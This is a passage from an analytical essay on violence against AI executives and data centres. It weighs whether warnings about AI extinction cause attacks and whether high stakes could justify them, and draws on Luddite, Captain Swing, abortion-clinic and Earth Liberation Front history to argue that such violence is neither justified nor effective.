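About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but only two attacks meet the CSIS definition. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges this gap and replies that grievances are necessary for such violence but not sufficient. However, a necessary condition that half the population meets is of little use for prediction. If every attacker and half of all adults had a grievance about AI, learning that a person had one would only double the estimated chance that they would attack. If one adult in 1,000 met some other necessary condition, learning that a person met it would multiply the chance by 1,000. Rare necessary conditions, such as feeling a personal duty to use violence, are therefore more useful for prediction.

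The accountability gap also fits the known cases poorly. Altman is the most recognisable executive in the industry, and Gibson had publicly supported a particular building in his own district. Each man was identifiable with a decision that some people hated, so whoever attacked them did not need a substitute for an anonymous system. The accountability gap would better fit an attack by someone who lost benefits or a job through an automated decision and targeted something only loosely connected with it. No such attack over AI is publicly known.

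The gap also partly predates AI. In *On Violence* (1970), the philosopher Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, and argued that its growth makes violence more attractive because it leaves people with no one to take their grievances to. If large organisations had this effect long before AI, Veilleux-Lepage has to show that automated decisions make it worse. They might, because a program usually cannot make an exception, as a clerk sometimes can.

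He is more convincing on extinction fears, a grievance he says depends on a credible story about future harm and a belief that lawful ways of preventing it have failed. The allegations about Moreno-Gama fit the first condition, and the title of the document he was reportedly carrying, *Your Last Warning*, suggests that he also thought time was short. But thousands of others read the same arguments, held the same fear and wrote to their representatives. Differences in people's circumstances, the company they keep and what they think they are permitted to do must explain much of why only some turn to violence.

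Whether people commit violence also depends on opportunity. People attacked about 90 phone masts in Britain in 2020, although the harm they blamed on 5G was imaginary. The masts stood unguarded in ordinary streets, the method needed no skill, and videos of earlier fires circulated online. Attacking a guarded executive takes planning and travel, and the attacker can probably expect prison. If anger over AI turned towards equipment as exposed as the masts, the number of attacks could rise quickly even if the anger grew no stronger.

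Two attacks are far too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Researchers could learn more by comparing people convicted of threatening AI executives or officials over data centres with members of the same forums who never threatened anyone. However, this would tell them more about threats than about attacks.

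## Whether the stakes justify violence and whether warnings cause it

Many people have read the same warnings about AI as Moreno-Gama and harmed nobody. Some critics take this as a sign that they do not believe the warnings. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* asks what moral framework lets people who expect extinction stop at op-eds and speeches. Others use the point as a taunt. After the attack on Altman's house, Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected posts that called people who fear AI cowards or liars for staying peaceful. These critics rely on an argument with four premises:

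1. *The danger is likely.* Advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. *An attack would reduce it.* Harming AI companies or their staff would make extinction less probable.
3. *No peaceful means would do as well.*
4. *The harm is morally permitted.*

The argument needs all four.

### How likely the danger is

People have often predicted that technology would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and points out that civilisation is still here. This record is a reason to be sceptical of new predictions, because survivors of famine or pollution could have confirmed that the forecasters were right. It is weaker evidence about extinction, which would leave nobody to report it. The article also accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

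Doubt about the danger may not defeat the argument, though. Someone who judges strictly by expected value would find the stakes high enough even at a 1% risk, so most of the dispute is about the other premises.

### Whether an attack would reduce it

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that an attack would not work. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. No single researcher knows the secret to building superintelligence, and a system built in one country could kill people in all the others.

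A fire at an executive's gate does not close a company for even a day, and closing one permanently could delay superintelligence by only a few months or not at all. If, to use invented numbers, four companies would reach superintelligence in 36, 38, 39 and 42 months, permanently closing the leader would delay it by two months, and closing any one of the others would not delay it.

Violence is less useful against AI than against some other targets, because stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. Yudkowsky points out that, by contrast, stopping one coal-fired power station prevents some pollution, and opponents of abortion count every abortion prevented as a gain.

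Readers of his essay objected that a real attacker might instead hope to buy time or frighten others into leaving the work. Intimidation could put some people off, but the evidence from a better-organised campaign gives little reason to expect success. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing until negotiations began to limit it, and the 2015 agreement cut it by about 98%. The killings may have slowed the programme, but nobody has shown by how much. Attacks on AI companies would also give them a reason to work in secret, which would make them harder to inspect under a treaty.

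Violence can also reduce support for a cause. Yudkowsky writes that non-violent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police forces. A reader who had reviewed research on protests was about 80% confident that violent protests do not work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Another reader replied that successful violent movements tend to hide or excuse their violence afterwards, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. These objections are fair for revolutions, which have little in common with a lone attack on an executive.

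Yudkowsky also tells young people who fear AI to notice who is daring them to be violent. He argues that supporters of faster development would be afraid to encourage attacks if they thought attacks would stop AI. Some of the people posting taunts probably wanted to win an argument and had not considered the consequences, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about whether attacks would work than he suggests.

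### Peaceful means and moral limits

Yudkowsky's pessimism gives some support to the claim that peaceful means are inadequate. In 2023 he proposed a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI, then wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt it and that he expected everyone to die. But the claim depends on how peaceful methods compare with an attack. If a treaty has a 2% chance of success and an attack has none, the treaty is still the better choice.

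According to Wes Martin's RealClearMarkets article, *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, Moreno-Gama told a podcast that people needed to "exhaust all our peaceful means" first. They had not done so by April 2026, when congressional elections in which AI was an issue were less than seven months away and no government had yet put a treaty on superintelligence to a vote. Yudkowsky's preferred precedent is nuclear weapons. Treaties and inspections kept the number of nuclear states far lower than many people had feared in the 1940s, when they thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building the weapons.

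The moral premise is the hardest to meet. Most legal systems and moral philosophers allow defensive force only when the threat is imminent, nothing less would stop it, and the force is proportionate to the harm. Many also require that the target be responsible for the threat. It is doubtful at best that an executive who sincerely thinks his product will be safe meets that condition, and the people around him have done nothing to create the threat. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that after the fire Altman published a photograph of his husband and toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker.

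An attacker also relies on his own forecast. If the chance of extinction is 10%, nine times in ten there is no disaster to prevent, even if the attack would work. A rule that allowed anyone confident of a catastrophe to kill would also have allowed Kaczynski's bombings. It would let an accelerationist who thinks that delaying AI will cause millions of deaths attack campaigners for a pause. Mowshowitz quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that an investor had already called for violence against Marcus.

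When Mowshowitz claimed that political violence is never acceptable, readers objected by pointing to rebellions against corrupt states. Most people also admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. Those officers were trying to stop mass murder that was already happening, and their government had abolished elections and independent courts. An American who fears future AI is responding to a forecast, and can vote, sue and demonstrate.

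The best-known campaigners reject the argument that the stakes justify violence, though for different reasons. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI objected on moral grounds, writing that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for", as quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said that "violence will not help", according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*. Yudkowsky mainly argues that violence would fail, which has led critics to suspect that he would approve if it worked. Mowshowitz replies that people argue about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees such attacks are wrong. A practical argument may also reach someone who has stopped listening to moral ones, but it will not persuade anyone who is convinced that his own attack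 would succeed.

### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

Critics who argue that fear of extinction leads to violence often cite an article by Yudkowsky that TIME published on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. He did not sign it and thought a six-month pause was too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computer clusters, limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, lower that limit over time, and track every specialised chip sold.

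He also wrote that if intelligence showed a country that had refused to join building a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should treat preventing extinction as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and accept some risk of such an exchange.

Critics have read Yudkowsky's remarks on airstrikes against data centres in three main ways. Some treat them as a call for violence in general. Blaze Media's *The doomer delusion* (2026) compares such airstrikes to a Molotov cocktail thrown through Altman's window. Others have claimed that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes. More careful critics objected that he wanted to attack countries that had never signed an agreement. A reader of his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* on the Effective Altruism Forum was alarmed that a prominent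 member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to such strikes, even against nuclear powers.

Yudkowsky replied in two additions to the article within days. He denied having proposed the use of nuclear weapons, and said he wanted governments to accept the risk that another country would retaliate with them. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate should state the harm that enforcement could do. He also distinguished lawful force from unlawful force, although he did not think lawful force was always right. In 2026 he explained that lawful force is more predictable, because a government announces its rules and people can avoid its force by obeying them, whereas nobody can plan around an unknown number of private attackers.

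This answers the comparison with a Molotov cocktail, but not the objection that a sympathetic reader raised in a LessWrong comment on the TIME article. He thought that anyone who wants a treaty to work must accept its violent enforcement, and he respected Yudkowsky for admitting it, but he said that legal force is still violence. He mentioned the American bombing of Vietnam, which few people would call non-violent.

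The objection about countries outside the treaty is stronger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only its members, and India, Pakistan and Israel developed nuclear weapons outside it without suffering military attack. Yudkowsky conceded that his proposal was extraordinary and offered Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent. A reader replied under the TIME text that the raid had not been lawful either, and the United Nations Security Council did condemn it unanimously. The Council could make an airstrike on a data centre lawful by authorising it, but any of its five permanent members can veto this, including Russia, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a country that might refuse to join. A strike there would be predictable, because the allies would have announced it, but probably illegal.

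### Blame for the April attack

Others charge that warnings of extinction cause violence even when the people giving them oppose it. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of those who want to pause or stop AI "always had the potential to cause violence". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real-world consequences, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*.

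In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, says that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" without any explicit call for violence. She points out that Moreno-Gama's stated fear was of extinction, not unemployment or pollution. If the allegations are true, this is good evidence that the warnings influenced his choice of target. This reasoning does not apply to the shooting at Gibson's home, where the note mentioned only data centres.

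The investor Garry Tan makes a much stronger claim in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. If it were, such attacks would be common, because thousands of people hold the same beliefs. Tan also describes the suspect as a member of PauseAI, which the group denies.

One reply is that a true warning remains valuable even if a few people misuse it. Yudkowsky writes that society should not let the possible actions of any "madman" decide what everyone else may discuss. American law takes a similar position. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone falls far short of that standard.

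However, people can be partly responsible for harm without breaking the law. A reader told Mowshowitz that drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. But drunk driving has almost no benefit, whereas a warning might save many lives if the danger is real. Ball and Weiss-Blatt would therefore need to show either that the danger is small or that people could describe it in a less inflammatory way.

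The second course seems more promising. Mowshowitz defends saying that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that they brought an attack on themselves. Unlike a forecast of cause and effect, an accusation of mass murder implies that a particular person deserves punishment.

Some OpenAI staff objected to Lehane's argument. One, whom The News International names only as Wolfe, condemned the violence and accepted that a few people may have encouraged it. But he thought it harmful to call all critics of AI "doomers" and to suggest they keep their concerns to themselves.

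The industry has also issued many of the same warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Martin says that Moreno-Gama's manifesto quotes Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and his estimate of a 25% chance that things will go very badly. Martin adds that the FBI had not released the manifesto, so these details need confirmation. If warnings make the people who give them responsible for attacks, the executives share responsibility. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, accepts this and asks industry leaders to describe the risks factually.

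### Claims that AI is inevitable

Optimistic talk about AI may also contribute to violence. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) quotes experts who think that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Such talk suggests that voting and protest are pointless, which is the third premise of the argument for violence.

Research on other causes gives this some support. In 2011 the psychologist Nicole Tausch and colleagues published studies of Muslims in India and Britain and of German students protesting against tuition fees. People who thought their group could achieve its aims were more willing to take part in ordinary protest, while those who thought it could not tended to be more supportive of violence or illegal action. These findings were mostly correlations, and people who already favour violence may belittle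 peaceful methods to justify it.

Believing that AI is inevitable may also make people give up. If nothing can stop AI, an attack cannot either, which leaves only revenge or publicity as a motive. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the industry of presenting technical progress as a law of nature, but that message seems as likely to cause apathy as violence.

### Experiments on violent language

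Abrams argues that belief in a coming apocalypse can make people more willing to accept extreme acts. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. A belief that common can be only a small part of the explanation for violence. Experiments give better evidence about cause because researchers randomly assign what each person reads.

In a 2014 study, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed a national sample of Americans campaign advertisements with either mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for voters, or neutral wording. The metaphors did not clearly change the average person's support for violence against political authorities, but they multiplied that support among people who were aggressive in everyday life, especially young adults. Even so, if one person in ten were aggressive and support among them doubled from 10% to 20%, overall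 support would rise by only one percentage point.

Careless respondents are less of a problem here than in ordinary polls, because people who answer at random do so whichever advertisement they see. Their answers tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. The main weakness is that the effect appeared in a subgroup, and subgroup results are more likely to be flukes.

Later experiments found mixed effects. In 2018 Kalmoe, Joshua Gubler and David Wood reported that violent metaphors pushed aggressive partisans further apart on policy but brought less aggressive ones closer together. Katherine Clayton and colleagues repeatedly showed people Trump's posts attacking the 2020 election. The posts reduced trust in elections among his supporters but had no measurable effect on general support for political violence.

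Kalmoe's work drew on research into violent media. A 2010 analysis by the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues put the correlation between violent video games and aggressive behaviour at roughly 0.2, which would account for about 4% of the differences in aggression between people. Other researchers later argued that journals' preference for positive results had inflated the laboratory findings.

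None of these experiments used warnings about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closer in 2025, with three experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. The researchers did not measure approval of violence.

Even a perfect opinion experiment could miss an effect of warnings on violence. If warnings led one listener in 50 million to commit an attack, an experiment with 5,000 participants would have a one in 10,000 chance of including such a person. Finding no average change in opinion therefore would not rule out that warnings cause attacks, and finding a small change would not establish that they do.

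### Telling a cause from a pretext

Comparisons outside the laboratory can mislead too. In 2019 Ayal Feinberg and two colleagues reported that counties which hosted a Trump rally in 2016 had 226% more hate incidents than similar counties. Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton repeated the analysis and found an even larger apparent effect for Hillary Clinton's rallies. When they accounted for population, both effects largely disappeared, because candidates hold rallies in populous counties.

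Warnings about AI might make someone violent, or they might give a person who was already close to violence a target and an excuse. The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

| Evidence | If warnings make people violent | If they supply only a target or an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Fear of AI comes before interest in violence | Interest in violence comes first |
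| Other targets | The attacker considered only AI targets | He also considered unrelated ones |
| Similar people who never heard the warnings | They attack less often | They attack other targets about as often |
| Threats after a widely reported warning | The total number rises | Threats over AI rise and others fall |

The known facts about Moreno-Gama are incomplete. According to Martin, he once thought ChatGPT was "awesome" for cheating on homework and became a self-described crusader after reading critics such as Yudkowsky. The documents that prosecutors describe list only AI executives and investors as targets. Both facts suggest that the critics influenced him. His reported admiration for the attack on Thompson and his lawyer's account of acute psychosis suggest other influences. His medical history might show which influence came first. Mowshowitz says nobody knows how much the rhetoric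 changed him and how much he sought it out.

If the warnings made him violent, the attack might not have happened without them, but if they only directed him to Altman, he might have attacked someone else instead.

Researchers would need many more cases to measure any effect of warnings on violence. Suppose that one young man in 100,000 threatens a public figure each year, and that an online forum about AI risk has 10,000 young men as members. Even if the forum tripled that rate, its members would make about one threat every three years instead of one every ten. Studying threats across many forums, including ones about other frightening subjects, would give an answer sooner.

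The timing of attacks could also help show whether warnings cause violence, but the events that prompt warnings also frighten people directly. Mowshowitz guesses that anxiety about Anthropic's new model Mythos triggered the April attack. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and his warnings drew worldwide attention. The CSIS analysis published the next month still counted only two attacks, but attacks are so rare that a month without one is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect.

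## What movements and governments do to raise or lower violence

Nobody can reliably predict which few people will attack out of fear or anger over AI, but campaigners and governments can make attacks more or less common. The best evidence comes from older conflicts over a single issue, such as the four in this table, where historians can see what ended or contained the violence.

| Conflict | Main dates | Toll | What ended or contained it |
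|---|---|---|---|
| Luddite machine-breaking, England | 1811–1816 | One mill owner murdered, several attackers shot, 17 men hanged at York alone | Soldiers, trials, some wage rises, cheaper food |
| Captain Swing riots, England | 1830–1832 | Rioters killed nobody; 19 of them hanged, about 500 transported | Trials, some wage rises, fewer machines |
| Attacks on US abortion clinics | Since 1977 | 11 murders, 42 bombings and 200 arsons by 2022 | A federal law and prosecutions reduced blockades; killings have continued |
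| Earth Liberation Front, United States | 1996 to the late 2000s | No deaths, tens of millions of dollars in damage | An informer and long prison sentences |

### English machine-breakers

The Luddites were textile workers who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In March 1811, stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing the knitting frames of employers who cut their pay or used the frames to make shoddy goods. They had worked with such frames for generations and objected to how particular employers used them. In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their jobs, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked factories with power looms. That April, defenders of a Yorkshire mill fatally shot two attackers, and Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

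Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. Some employers had already raised wages, and food became cheaper over the following year, so the hangings were probably not the only reason the attacks died down.

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England earned much of their winter pay by beating grain out of the straw by hand, until threshing machines took this work away. In 1830 they began to riot. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth counted 3,000 riots in two years, the largest unrest in England since 1700, according to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots Workers and Threshing Machines in the 1830s* (2019). Rioters destroyed threshing machines, burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who handled poor relief, and sent threatening letters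 signed by an invented "Captain Swing".

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines contributed to these riots, since hunger and low wages alone could have caused them, and found that the machines were an important cause. New data on where farmers used the machines showed more riots in parishes that had them. That alone proves little, because farmers may have bought machines where labourers were already rebellious. The economists therefore used differences in soil, which did not depend on how rebellious labourers were. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop the machines threshed best. If parishes with heavier soil had both more machines and more riots, the machines probably link the two. The method fails if heavy soil led to riots in some other way, for instance because wheat farming left more people idle in winter.

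The machines caused less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made people poor. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Voth concludes that governments need welfare systems that share the gains from new technology with people who lose out. That conclusion applies to workers who lose their jobs to AI, but unemployment pay would not calm somebody who expects AI to kill everyone.

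The riots may also have achieved something. In a 2017 working version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. The abstract of the published article omits this result, so it deserves less weight than the others. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The rioters, who could not vote, therefore probably helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, although it did not give farm labourers the vote.

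### Attacks on abortion clinics

After the US Supreme Court made abortion legal nationwide in 1973, millions of opponents protested, lobbied and voted, and some blockaded or attacked clinics. The National Abortion Federation, an association of abortion providers, has counted attacks since 1977. In 1988 and 1989 it recorded almost 400 blockades, in which protesters sat in front of clinic doors, and about 24,000 arrests. A doctor was murdered for the first time in March 1993, and four more people died in attacks on clinics in 1994.

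The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which Congress passed in May 1994, made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people from obtaining or providing abortions. Picketing, praying and trying to persuade patients remained lawful. The act also protects people entering places of worship.

The federation counted 66 blockades in 1993, 25 in 1994 and 5 in 1995. The law probably explains some of this decline, but the number had already fallen by two thirds between 1989 and 1993, as courts imposed fines and longer sentences. Arson did not rise as blockades declined, which is evidence against the fear that people prevented from using civil disobedience would turn to arson. The law did less to stop killers. Attackers murdered two more people in 1998, one in 2009 and three in 2015. Someone who blocks a door every month can expect another arrest and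 may decide to stop, but someone prepared to spend life in prison is much harder to deter.

In January 2025 Donald Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the act, and the Justice Department restricted its use to extraordinary cases. If blockades return in large numbers, that will be better evidence that the law worked than their fall in 1994 was.

In a 2011 article, the economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer studied more than 300 acts of extreme violence against abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. They found that attacks reduced abortions in the area where they happened, but many women travelled to clinics elsewhere, so the overall reduction was much smaller. An attack on one AI company would probably have even less effect, since computing work moves between cities more easily than patients do.

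### The Earth Liberation Front

In 1992, activists from the environmental group Earth First! founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) in Brighton, England, to carry out sabotage while Earth First! concentrated on open protest. The ELF had no membership list or leaders. Anyone could act in its name by following its guidelines, which required them to take precautions against harming people or animals.

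American cells of the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) began setting fires in 1996. Their best-known attack destroyed buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in October 1998 and caused about $12 million in damage. In 2005 an FBI official called environmental and animal rights extremists the country's most serious domestic terrorism threat, although the ELF had killed nobody. The group's guidelines against harming people may have helped prevent deaths, but so did luck, because arson endangers firefighters and anyone asleep in a building.

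Investigators broke the most destructive cell with the help of one member, Jacob Ferguson, who agreed to wear a hidden recorder while visiting his old friends. Arrests began in December 2005, and ten people received sentences of about three to thirteen years in 2007. The cell had set its last fire in 2001, so the arrests cannot explain why it stopped. They probably discouraged others, since attacks in the ELF's name became rare by the end of the decade.

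### Open political channels

The English cases partly fit the idea that people turn to violence when lawful politics is closed to them. Machine-breaking drew thousands of people, whereas small numbers carried out the clinic arsons and ELF fires. When the Luddites rose, unions were illegal and few of the workers could vote. In 1812 the Nottinghamshire stocking-makers asked Parliament to regulate their trade, but the House of Commons weakened the bill and the House of Lords rejected it. However, people in England were also hungrier, and there were no professional police outside London, so closed politics cannot be the whole explanation.

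Being able to sue or vote does not satisfy everyone. Arsonists attacked the Vail resort after environmental groups lost a lawsuit to stop it from expanding into forest where lynx might live. Opponents of abortion could vote, but the Supreme Court had taken the main question away from voters. When the Court returned that question to the states in June 2022, violence did not fall at once. The National Abortion Federation recorded more arsons and burglaries in 2022 than in 2021, with much of the increase in states where abortion remained legal.

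Opponents of data centres have unusually accessible ways to influence decisions. A resident can learn about a project, speak at a meeting, and win, as opponents did in hundreds of local bans and in the city votes of November 2026. But local decisions also leave some people on the losing side. Someone shot at Ron Gibson's door five days after a commission approved the project he supported. Losing is easier to accept when the decision can be reversed, but a finished data centre may stand for decades, even if voters replace the councillors who approved it. Councils could therefore reduce the risk of violence by leaving time for appeals before construction starts.

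Local bans offer little to people who want to stop advanced AI itself. A company that cannot build in one county can build in the next, just as patients travelled to other clinics. These campaigners need national laws and a treaty, but so far have neither. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the industry's main super PAC wants a single national law with light rules. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them with serious rules, people who fear extinction would have fewer lawful ways to press their case.

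The White House accord of September 2026 is a weak substitute for binding rules, because a company can ignore a voluntary promise without breaking any law. Campaigners had no vote on it and cannot sue if a company breaks it. Supporters can reasonably answer that it still gives journalists and legislators a standard for judging the companies. The accord's effect on violence probably depends on what the government does next. Opponents have a reason to keep lobbying if the government treats it as a first step, but using it to justify refusing a law would support the belief that ordinary politics has failed.

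### Control of the radical flank

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme methods than the majority. Experiments suggest that it can make moderates more popular, though moderates often fear that it will discredit them. In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the same movement varied.

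In one study, participants supported a moderate group more when a second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and people identified with it more easily. A radical agenda did not have this effect when the second group's tactics were peaceful. This suggests that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little for PauseAI, though the contrast with Stop AI's blockades may help it slightly.

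The result has some support outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil identified more with the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But blocking a road is much milder than shooting at a house, and neither study shows that a radical flank helps a movement achieve its goals.

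Research on larger campaigns is less favourable to radical flanks. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that far more people will join a march or a strike than an armed group. In 2015 Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that non-violent campaigns with an armed flank sometimes succeeded despite the armed groups but seldom because of them, and that armed groups tended to reduce participation.

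These figures do not apply neatly to AI. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is already hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth has found that success rates for both violent and nonviolent campaigns have fallen since 2010. Nobody in the AI dispute is trying to overthrow a government. The finding about participation is the most relevant, because a campaign for a treaty needs millions of voters, and many of them would leave a movement they associated with firebombs.

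A movement can gain from the contrast with violent people only if the public can tell them apart. When commentators linked PauseAI to the attack on Sam Altman's house, the group could answer that its rules forbid violence and that the suspect had never formally joined. A group without written rules or a members' list would have found this harder to prove. The ELF, by contrast, let anyone use its name, so every fire set in its name counted against it, and it could not expel anyone.

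Movements have sometimes changed their methods after somebody was hurt. Some environmentalists used to hammer metal spikes into trees to deter loggers. In 1987 a saw blade shattered on a spike in a California mill and badly injured a worker, George Alexander. In 1990 Judi Bari, an Earth First! organiser who wanted timber workers as allies, persuaded activists in northern California to renounce spiking. She gave up a cheap and effective tactic for a chance to work with the people it endangered. Stop AI could make a similar choice and seek allies among employees of the companies it blockades.

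Expelling people who advocate violence does not always stop them from committing it. Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, argued on national television that killing abortion doctors was justified. His church excommunicated him in 1993, and in July 1994 he shot dead a doctor and the doctor's escort in Florida. Expulsion protected the church's reputation, but it may have cut Hill off from some of the people who could have argued with him. The underground cells della Porta studied also became more extreme as they lost contact with their sympathisers.

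Stop AI's ban on talk of violence, which led Daniel Moreno-Gama to stop posting, kept its forum peaceful but gave nobody a reason to find out what he intended. Since most lone attackers tell somebody beforehand, a more useful rule would also specify when moderators should question a person privately and when they should call the police. Stop AI's members raised the alarm in November 2025, when they feared that one of their co-founders might attack OpenAI. The company told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothing with its logo, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged threat from activist*. It is embarrassing for a group to report a founder to the company it protests against, and other groups will be more willing to do so if companies do not use such warnings against them.

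### Narrow and indiscriminate policing

Donatella della Porta's 1995 comparison of Italy and West Germany after 1960 is the best-known study of how policing affects protest. When police treated everybody at a demonstration as an enemy, many moderates stopped protesting, and some of those who continued concluded that the state could not be reformed. Militants she studied often said that a beating or a friend's death had changed them. When police dealt only with people who broke the law, violent groups found it harder to recruit. But police also tend to be harsher where protesters are already violent, so part of the link may run from violence to harsh policing.

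In August 1971 Northern Ireland's government, with the British army, began to imprison suspected republicans without trial. Soldiers arrested 342 people on the first day, nearly all of them Catholics, and released about 100 of them within two days because the lists of suspects were so poor. The conflict killed about 30 people that year before the raids and about 140 after them. In a 2009 study, Gary LaFree and colleagues tested the effects of imprisonment without trial and five other British measures, and found that most did not reduce attacks and some seemed to increase them.

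Policing in the conflicts over abortion and the environment has targeted illegal acts in some cases and peaceful activists in others. The FACE Act prohibits only certain acts, so an opponent of abortion can obey it without giving up the cause. The informer in the ELF case recorded people who had already set fires. But in May 1990 police arrested Judi Bari, the organiser who was doing most to keep her movement peaceful, after a bomb exploded under the seat of her car. She had renounced tree-spiking weeks earlier. The police suspected her of carrying the bomb, but prosecutors never charged her. In 2002 a jury awarded her estate and a fellow activist $4.4 million for violations of their rights.

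Eric McDavid's case also involved an informer, but she was a young woman paid to inform, who joined his circle before it had attacked anything and encouraged it to make plans. In 2008 a judge sentenced him to almost 20 years in prison. He left prison in 2015, after the government admitted withholding documents from his lawyers. Informers therefore need rules about whom they may approach and what they may offer.

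Police face the same choice with opponents of data centres. They can look for whoever shot at Gibson's house and follow up explicit threats, or they can monitor everyone who campaigns against the buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people have attended meetings about data centres and 5 of them are planning violence. A program reads all their public posts, flags all 5, and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, which gives a list of about 1,005 people. If police visited everyone on the list, 199 out of 200 visits would be to harmless people, and each visit could persuade somebody that lawful protest brings trouble. Starting from threats that people have actually made would give a much shorter list.

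Monitoring can also spread from police to companies. During the 2016 and 2017 protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, the pipeline's owner hired a private security firm, TigerSwan. The firm compared the protesters with jihadist fighters and shared information with the police, according to internal documents published by The Intercept. Oklahoma and Louisiana then raised the penalties for trespassing on pipelines and other "critical infrastructure".

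Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the Trump administration to give AI that status too. Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, fears that officials could then treat opponents of data centres as extremists or terrorists. He presents the group as an AI booster, although it campaigns for stricter AI regulation and may mainly want better protection for AI systems. A legislature could reduce the danger by limiting extra penalties to sabotage and leaving those for trespass unchanged.

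### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

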